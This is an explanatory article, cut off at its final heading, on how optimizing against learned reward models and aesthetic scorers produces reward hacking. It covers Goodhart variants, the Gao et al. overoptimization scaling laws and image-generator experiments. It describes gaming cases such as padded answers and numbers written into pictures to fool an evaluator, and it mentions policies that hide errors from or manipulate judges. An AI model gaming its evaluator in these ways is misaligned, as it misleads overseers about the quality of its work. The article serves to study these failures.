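# How Optimized Outputs Exploit Learned Evaluators in AI Systems, and How This Compares with Supernormal Stimuli in Animals

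## Learned evaluators and what happens when they are optimized against

A learned evaluator is a machine-learning model that gives an output, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated picture, a score predicting how well people would judge it. Developers train the evaluator on examples of human judgement, then use its scores to select another model's outputs or to train that model. In that role, the evaluator is called a reward model. The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well with a reward model fitted to human preferences.

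The method can greatly improve a model's outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of an ordinary GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. If developers push the score too far, though, they get outputs that the evaluator rates highly but people do not want, such as padded answers, oversaturated pictures, odd verbal habits and sometimes nonsense.

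### Why developers train a model to predict judgement

Many goals are easy to recognize but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express "well scrambled" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well without scrambling the egg well. Demonstrating the task does not always help either, because a person cannot easily show a non-human machine with many joints how to move.

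Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people about less than 1% of their system's behaviour and trained a model to predict the rest of the judgements. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They used comparisons because, in some domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

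### From comparisons to a single score

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the comparisons into scores. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The gap between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

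To build a reward model for text, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They show it pairs of answers and adjust it to reduce the loss −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer). If the model scores the preferred answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores it two points below, the loss is 2.13 and the adjustment is larger. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The method has changed little since. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained with the same formula.

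The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction. The scale has no natural zero and no ceiling, so no score is suspiciously high in itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of value. The score also combines many qualities into a single number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this compression and points out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score.

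Learned evaluators predict people's preferences between ordinary answers about as well as the data allow. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of the labelers whose rankings they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. These figures apply to answers like those the labelers had ranked, but optimization changes the kind of answer the evaluator has to score.

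### Three ways to raise the score

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a learned evaluator. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest scorer. The policy doesn't change, so the method can only find answers that the policy would sometimes have given anyway.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Each round starts from the policy the previous round produced, so small shifts add up. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the new policy gave an answer a higher probability than the original policy had, to limit the damage from optimizing the score too hard.

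The third method follows the evaluator's gradient, which is the rate at which its score changes with each number in its input. Developers can calculate this because the evaluator is a neural network. They can shift every pixel in a picture slightly in the direction that raises the score, recalculate, and repeat. They can also extend the calculation to the parameters of an image generator and adjust them so that all its pictures move towards higher scores. With images, the method can reach inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. It is harder to apply to text because words can't be changed by small amounts.

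KL divergence measures how far any of this has moved the policy. Take an output of the optimized policy, divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and take the logarithm. The average over the optimized policy's outputs is the KL divergence:

KL = average of log( p_optimized(output) / p_start(output) )

The KL divergence is zero if the policy has not changed. If a policy now gives only the answers that used to be its top 1%, in the same relative proportions, each of those answers has become 100 times as likely and the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, researchers use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as the exact value.

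KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods because it counts every change in the policy, including those that don't affect the score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that best-of-n and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality when the two methods had equal average reward, although reinforcement learning had changed the policy more.

### Proxy, target and overoptimization

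The proxy score is the score that developers optimize. The target is the quality that score is meant to stand for, such as how helpful an answer really is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimization" to mean optimizing against a learned model so hard that the target falls while the proxy score still rises. Reward hacking, a related term, means getting a high proxy score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator rather than through the intended quality.

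Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that an overoptimized policy does improve on the proxy, even on prompts it never trained on. Because the fault is in the proxy, testing the policy on new prompts with the same evaluator will not reveal it.

The general observation is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when people use them for control.

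### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The length of a chatbot's answers can illustrate all four. Suppose longer answers tend to be better among those people have compared, and the evaluator has learned to score longer answers higher.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. Longer answers are better on average, but some of them ramble, and an evaluator that rewards length overrates those. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore favours errors that raise the score as well as quality. Gao and colleagues calculate the size of this effect when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, an answer that scores four points above average is expected to be only two points better than average. Expected quality still rises with the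 score, but more slowly, so this kind of noise cannot by itself make harder optimization harmful.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches outputs so unlike the evaluator's training examples that the earlier relationship between its scores and quality no longer holds. If people compared only short and medium answers, the data don't show whether a very long one is better still, but the evaluator may keep giving higher scores to longer answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in true reward in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart. They also mention seeing optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

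**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the proxy correlates with the target but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, because information takes words to convey. A policy that adds words without adding information then raises its score without improving the answer. This can happen even at lengths common in the evaluator's training data, as when a 100-word answer is padded to 200 words.

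**Adversarial Goodhart** requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the people who set the measure. For example, if a policy with its own goal had learned that the evaluator favours length, it could use a long answer to get a mistake or unwanted advice past the evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were listing manipulation of judges and concealed errors among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

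### A worked example with answer length

Suppose an evaluator learns from people's comparisons of answers that are 50 to 300 words long. In that range, true quality rises by one point for every 50 words. Past 300 words, answers become repetitive and quality falls by 0.8 points for every further 100 words, but the comparisons include no answers that long. The evaluator learns only the first pattern, one point per 50 words, and applies it at every length.

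| Length in words | In the training range? | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 200 | yes | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 300 | yes | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 400 | no | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| 600 | no | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| 800 | no | 16.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | no | 20.0 | 0.4 |

Testing the evaluator on new comparisons from the same range would reveal no error. A 300-word answer scores two points higher than a 200-word one on both scales, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it an 88% chance of winning, and people do choose it 88% of the time. For a 1,000-word answer against a 300-word one, the proxy scores predict that people would choose the longer answer more than 99.999% of the time, but they would choose it about 0.4% of the time.

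How much harm this does depends on how strongly the developer selects. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's answers run past 300 words and one in 1,000 reaches a limit of 1,000 words. With best-of-4 sampling, all four answers stay within 300 words 81% of the time, and the evaluator correctly picks the best one. With best-of-1,000 sampling, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer hits the limit, in which case the evaluator picks an answer worse than a typical 50-word one. Reinforcement learning can go further and make 1,000-word answers the norm. If the policy gave only 1,000-word answers, in the same relative proportions as before, its KL divergence from the starting policy would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A developer watching the proxy score would see it rise from 1 to 20 and have no sign that training should stop at 6.

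The example isolates extremal Goodhart, since the scores contain no noise and length really does improve answers up to 300 words. Manheim and Garrabrant call this version a change in regime, where the learned rule is right for the observed cases but a different rule holds beyond them. In a second version, model insufficiency, the learned rule is only approximate even for the observed cases. Quality might already be levelling off too slightly between 200 and 300 words for the evaluator to detect, and the small error there would grow large at 1,000.

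### The comparison with supernormal stimuli

Some animals seem to respond to exaggeration in much the same way. A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. For example, a bird may prefer an oversized dummy egg to its own. The bird's preference works well among real eggs, much as the evaluator's credit for length works well among answers of up to 300 words. This similarity leaves open whether the bird's response and the evaluator's score keep rising past the familiar range for the same reason, and whether understanding one helps explain or predict the other.

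## An experiment with a simulated judge

The answer-length example assumed a turning point at 300 words. To find a real one, researchers have to measure both the target and the proxy score at many stages of optimization. This is expensive with human judges, because the differences between stages are small and each measurement needs many comparisons. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Researchers had often seen overoptimization before then, but nobody had measured it carefully.

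### A reward model in place of people

The simulated judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human rankings for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues called it the gold model and treated its scores as the ground truth. For each comparison, a policy wrote two answers to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the researchers recorded only which score was higher. They collected 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

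The researchers then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with the gold model. In most runs, the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 already trained on human-written answers. They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. One point on the gold scale was one standard deviation.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one scored highest by a small proxy with 12 million parameters was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the highest-scoring was about a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times as high, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts change smoothly. As the number of answers grows, the average gold score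 rises and then falls, while the average proxy score keeps rising.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

The curves plot the gold score against a measure of how far the policy has moved. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats KL divergence as the amount of optimization done. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d = √KL, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability. Raising one answer's probability from 50% to 55% gives a KL divergence of 0.005. Raising it to 60%, twice the change, gives 0.020, four times as much, so the square root doubles along with the change.

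Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a is the gain per unit of distance and b is how quickly that gain shrinks. The researchers found both formulas by trying different forms on their data rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. A version with log(1 + d) avoids this problem, but it predicted the later part of the curve much worse.

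For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the gold score is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The score peaks there at a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The curve is a parabola, so the whole gain is lost at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b·e^(a/b − 1). The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The descent is therefore slower relative to the climb than it is for best-of-n sampling.

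With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives these scores:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The peak here is at about 1,400 answers, and more than half of the gain comes from the first four. Going far past the peak loses little of the gain, because the distance grows so slowly with n. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Without a penalty, its KL divergence in the experiments grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

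### A prediction made in advance

A formula chosen to fit a set of curves will naturally fit those curves. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The KL divergences at the two limits are:

n = 1,000: log 1,000 − 999/1,000 = 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909

n = 60,000: log 60,000 − 59,999/60,000 = 11.002 − 1.000 = 10.002

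The formula predicted the gold scores in the new range well. This was an advance prediction, because no result from beyond a KL divergence of about 6 could have influenced the choice of formula. But the extrapolation was fairly modest, since sixty times as many answers increase d by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. The researchers fitted a and b to the early part of each curve and checked the formula against the later part, but they had chosen the formula after seeing whole curves.

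These KL figures are upper bounds, but the analysis in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* implies that they are close to exact when each possible answer is very improbable, which is usually the case for long answers. If a prompt has only a few likely answers, the figures overstate how far the policy has moved.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

Larger proxies allowed more optimization and led to higher peaks. For best-of-n sampling, a and b both changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy, and only b fell as the proxies grew. A small fall in b changes the peak a lot because b sits inside an exponent. With a = 1, cutting b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

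More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The loss on the test comparisons was 0.684 with the repeated data and 0.655 with the new data, compared with 0.693 for random guessing.

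The researchers suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of how they reached that loss, and they found weak evidence for this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that gives reason to doubt it. The judges in this experiment wrote out which of two stories was better instead of giving a score. Some reasoned in writing first, and others answered immediately. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on stories that Reddit users had voted on.

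The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often on ordinary pairs of stories, but the gold model rated policies trained with the judges that answered at once higher in seven of eight matched settings. Raychev and colleagues also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. Training with a version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version that was 82.3% accurate. A judge's accuracy on familiar material evidently isn't enough to determine how reliable it remains once a policy starts to change during training. The two groups of judges also differed in how they were trained, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the worse results.

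### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy's flaws sooner than a smaller one, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

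Raychev and colleagues tested four policy sizes, and their results depended on the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that answered without reasoning first, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. When the judge reasoned first, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 of about 460 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end. These results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who measured KL divergence rather than training steps. But they make it unsafe to assume that a policy's size never matters.

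### A KL penalty works like stopping early

In principle, a KL penalty like the one Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT could produce more real improvement for a given amount of change in the policy. But when Gao and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths, the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without a penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training sooner would have.

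The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the gap between the two grew. The researchers left the penalty out of all their other runs. They warned that the result might depend on the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how far the policy can move from its own recent versions. That limit seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, and they didn't know why.

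If a penalty works only by stopping the policy early, a strong one can stop it too early. The results of Raychev and colleagues are consistent with this. They tried five strengths of a similar constraint, and the gold rating peaked highest under the weakest, at 1,122 Elo points, compared with 357 under the strongest. A developer still can't tell from this when to stop, because real training has no gold score to watch.

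### Relabelling between rounds

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, train a new proxy on them and carry on. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this should help. Suppose the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy each time. If a and b stay the same, each round adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) to the gold score, and the k rounds together give:

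R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Relabelling therefore adds b·d·log k to the score. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, a policy at d = 4.5 has a gold score of 1.8 after one round, but would score 4.3 if it covered the same distance in four rounds. The gain comes entirely from the b term, so relabelling does not reduce losses already included in the a term.

The formula also implies that with k rounds, the highest possible score is k times as high and k times as far away. This can't hold indefinitely, since ten rounds would always give ten times the improvement. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when k is large and each round is very short.

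In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated judge of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 410 million and proxy reward models of 70 million. After one round, pushing the policy past a KL divergence of about 200 made its gold score, which the simulated judge assigns, negative. After four rounds, the score stayed positive past that point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained at the end.

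The best approach was to pool the comparisons from every round and restart from the original policy each time. When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead, as the formula assumes, the average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth round. The formula describes short rounds, so this isn't a clean test of it. Wolf and colleagues trained for so long in each round that the policy had overoptimized before the new comparisons arrived, and it then failed to recover.

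### Which Goodhart effects the constants measure

Gao and colleagues linked their two constants to Manheim and Garrabrant's kinds of Goodhart effect. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with d. If noise in the proxy were the only problem, the gold score would also rise linearly, but less steeply. They therefore took the difference between the proxy's slope and a as the amount of regressional Goodhart, the effect of this noise. Causal Goodhart would produce much the same pattern.

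The paper attributes the b term, which makes the gold score fall, mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, b is smaller for larger proxies because their scores stay reliable further from the training data. This also explains why relabelling affects b, since it adds comparisons from the new range of outputs the policy produces.

The experiment doesn't test this division directly. A reader of an online post about the paper doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Gao and colleagues replied that one part of regressional Goodhart does separate neatly, but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

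Not every flawed proxy makes quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same amount to every true score. It still ranks answers perfectly, so optimizing against it does no harm. Other proxies can make quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the answers that optimization selects.

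### What a simulated judge cannot show

The gold model is also a learned evaluator, and it has flaws. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so the experiment counts it as an improvement. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation. They measured the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but real training has a further gap between the labels and what people want, since a labeler may, for instance, approve an answer that only looks right.

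The gold model and the proxies were also all versions of GPT-3 and may have shared some flaws. A policy that exploits a shared flaw raises both scores, so the experiment doesn't detect the exploitation. In the 2023 version of the paper, Gao and colleagues added that the method therefore gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. This is one reason to use a gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design to test combinations of several reward models, gives another reason: human preferences are also too complex for a proxy to capture fully.

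In one setting of the story-writing work, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. A gold model may miss this kind of flaw, because a judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others start the same way. Raychev and colleagues also used a different, larger model to compare the stories produced with their two kinds of judge. It picked the stories produced with the judges that answered at once in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

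There is evidence that the rise and fall also happens with people. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which presents a simulator for testing training methods at low cost, compared three sources of labels. When the labels came from paid human workers, people rated the policy's answers higher at first as optimization increased, then lower. Labels from a varied pool of simulated judges, with random errors added, produced the same pattern. Labels from a single GPT-4 judge produced no decline, even though that judge agreed with people more often than the pool did.

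A developer relying on that GPT-4 judge would have concluded that much harder optimization was safe. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent labels may explain the difference. Human labels vary a good deal, which makes for a worse proxy, and GPT-4's labels varied much less. Inconsistent labels can't be necessary for a decline, though, because one occurred in the 2022 experiment, where the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent. Nor is a separate reward model necessary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes overoptimization in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

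### How far to optimize with a given amount of data

The 2022 formulas describe how the gold score changes with distance for a given proxy. They don't say how far a developer with, for example, 10,000 comparisons can usefully go. An experiment from September 2026 addresses that question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It comes with a mathematical argument that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to:

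√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy.

In the argument, each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The starting policy chooses answers independently of their quality. An upper limit on the gain then follows in two parts.

**The limit from K.** A standard inequality relates averages under two distributions. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy. Let f be t times the amount by which an answer's quality exceeds the mean, where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution the logarithm is then t²σ²/2, so t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which leaves:

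gain ≤ σ√(2K)

**The limit from M.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data say nothing about any other answer, so choosing one gives average quality and no expected gain. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of 2M answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws obeys a similar limit:

gain ≤ σ√(2·log(1 + 2M))

Both limits always apply, so the gain cannot exceed the lower one. The researchers also proved that a policy can achieve gains that grow at this rate. Comparing every pair within a small set of answers gives a full ranking, and favouring the top of that ranking as far as K allows is enough to achieve the rate. With 600 comparisons the set can have 34 answers, and with 300,000 it can have 774.

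More data therefore helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% for 500 times the data. The two limits meet at K = log(1 + 2M), which is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Optimization beyond that point can't raise the limit, so each additional useful unit of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. No real dataset could come close to supporting a reinforcement-learning run that reaches a KL divergence of 200.

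These crossing points are rough because the result determines only the rate of growth, not the exact values. The ranking method, for example, runs out of useful information at about half those KL divergences.

The experiments mainly tested the part of the law that concerns data. For each number of comparisons, M, the researchers tried best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and √M explained 80.3%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and its difference from √(log M) wasn't statistically significant. For the larger proxies, with error-free labels, √(log M) predicted significantly better. The pattern also held when the researchers added random errors that changed about a third of the labels. They didn't test it with human preferences or by training a policy.

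Under the law, the best achievable gain stops growing once K exceeds log M. It doesn't fall, because a policy can always leave part of its allowance unused. The fits can't show a decline either, because each point is the peak of its own curve and leaves out what happens when a developer continues past that peak.

The proof also assumes an ideal evaluator, whose score for each answer is the answer's expected quality given the comparisons. Such an evaluator would give an average score to an answer unlike any in its data, so optimizing a policy against it would not push the policy toward such answers. The trained networks in the 2022 experiment, however, gave some unfamiliar answers high scores, and the gold scores of the answers optimized against them fell.

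## Image generators tuned to please an aesthetic scorer

Overoptimization is easier to see in pictures than in text because a glance is often enough. Several of the best-known experiments used the LAION aesthetic predictor, a learned evaluator that rates a picture's attractiveness from 1 to 10. LAION is a non-profit that publishes image collections for training AI.

### How the predictor scores a picture

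The predictor works in two stages. First, CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, turns the picture into a list of numbers describing its content and style. A much smaller model then turns the list into a score. According to Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, this second model is linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

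score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + … + b

Here the f values are CLIP's numbers. The weights w and the constant b come from 176,000 human ratings of pictures.

Because the formula is linear, a feature that went with higher ratings among the rated pictures keeps raising the score however much it increases, much as every extra 50 words did in the answer-length example. Most of the highest-rated pictures were artworks, so features typical of art are likely to raise the score. The predictor also doesn't receive the prompt, so a painting of a lighthouse gets the same score whether the user asked for a lighthouse or a dog.

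Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, describe the second stage as a feed-forward network, which can also learn curved relationships. Even a curved relationship is reliable only for pictures similar to the ones that people rated.

### Tuning by reinforcement learning

Both papers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available diffusion model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, 50 in these experiments, until a picture that fits the prompt remains.

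Reinforcement learning normally uses the probability that the policy gave to each output. For a finished picture this is impractical to calculate, because a huge number of different sequences of steps could have led to it. Black and colleagues got around the problem by treating each step as a separate decision. At each step, the network predicts a slightly cleaner picture and the program adds a little random variation from a normal distribution. The formula for that distribution gives the exact probability of the step. They named the method denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. One round of training goes like this:

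1. The generator makes 256 pictures, and the program stores every intermediate stage.
2. The predictor scores the finished pictures.
3. The program compares each score with the running average for the same prompt.
4. It adjusts the generator's parameters to make the steps behind above-average pictures more probable and the steps behind below-average pictures less probable.

DDPO needs only the score, so it works with any evaluator, including one whose inner workings are unknown.

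The training prompts named 45 common animals. Stable Diffusion generated naturalistic images of them before training and artistic drawings afterward. The change carried over to animals not in the training prompts and, to a lesser extent, to everyday objects such as toasters and chairs.

It's debatable whether this counts as a failure of the evaluator. The people who supplied the ratings gave artworks the top marks, so the predictor had learned something true about their judgements. But they were rating existing pictures, and nobody had asked them whether a request for a wolf should produce a drawing of one. Black and colleagues used no KL penalty. They inspected the saved versions of each generator and chose the last one before the pictures began to deteriorate, so their published examples don't show the worst of the overoptimization.

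The scores Black and colleagues published for the aesthetic task are wrong. Clark and colleagues report that the original code for the aesthetic reward had a bug, and that Black reran the experiment for them. The corrected score is 7.4 after the predictor had scored 50,000 pictures. Because the bug was in the reward, it may have affected the training as well as the published scores.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

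Black and colleagues also used DDPO to make pictures match their prompts more closely. LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about images, described each picture, and a second program measured how similar the description was to the prompt. The original generator never managed to draw "a dolphin riding a bike", but training on many prompts together made its pictures much more faithful to some unusual prompts like this one. Nearly all of these pictures also became more cartoonlike, although the reward did not directly favor cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human activities appear mostly in cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily.

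Training worked less well for prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, where the generator learned to write the number into the picture. In one example, the garbled words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the number, so a picture could score well with the wrong number of animals. Researchers call this kind of input a typographic attack. People normally design such attacks, but here training found one by making high-scoring pictures more probable. Presumably, a picture with a few number-like shapes scored slightly higher than others for the same prompt, and later rounds of training made such shapes more common and more like writing.

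The turtles are a clearer case of reward hacking than the artistic animals because the prompt has a definite right answer, the picture is wrong, and the evaluator's error explains the score.

Optimizing for a score can also produce bad pictures when the score is accurate. Black and colleagues trained a generator to make pictures that were hard to compress, using the size of the compressed file as the reward. File size is an exact measurement that involves no learned evaluator, but it leaves out everything else people want from a picture. The generator first added sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produced only noise, with no recognizable animal.

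### Following the predictor's gradient

DDPO learns from one number per picture, while Clark and colleagues also used the predictor's gradient. Their method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning or DRaFT, has four steps:

1. The generator turns random noise into a finished picture.
2. The predictor scores it.
3. The program calculates how the score would change with each pixel, and from this how it would change with each adjustable parameter of the generator.
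4. It shifts the parameters in the direction that raises the score, and starts again with new noise.

To save memory, Clark and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also found that training worked better when they computed gradients through only the last of the 50 denoising steps, because gradients traced back through the whole sequence tended to grow out of control. Training still changed the whole image, because the generator uses the same parameters at every step.

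DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. The pictures improved at first, but with more training the generator kept producing almost the same high-scoring picture. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues randomly switched off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's internal units during training, which made no difference. They also added a reward for pictures that differed from one another. The pictures became more varied, but their aesthetic scores fell and some were overly stylized.

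Clark and colleagues also trained a generator with Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), an evaluator trained on people's choices between two pictures for the same prompt. HPSv2's input includes the prompt, so a picture of the wrong thing should score lower. The tuned generator made more colourful and less photographic pictures. When they trained the generator on a mix of HPSv2 and two other evaluators, it sometimes drew detailed scenes even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

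On a standard set of prompts, untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 0.270 on HPSv2, and seven other untuned generators averaged between 0.236 and 0.279. The best version of DRaFT raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average to 0.354. That gain is almost twice the gap between the lowest and highest averages of the untuned generators, which included much newer and larger models. People looking at the pictures would probably not see such a large improvement.

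Training with a different evaluator gives a rough idea of how much of the gain was specific to HPSv2. PickScore also learned from people's choices between pictures, and a generator tuned to PickScore reached 0.287 on HPSv2. Its gain was about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. The remaining four-fifths need not all be exploitation, since the two evaluators learned from different people and pictures. But if both had measured the same general quality accurately, much more of the gain should have carried over.

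### The price of a higher aesthetic score

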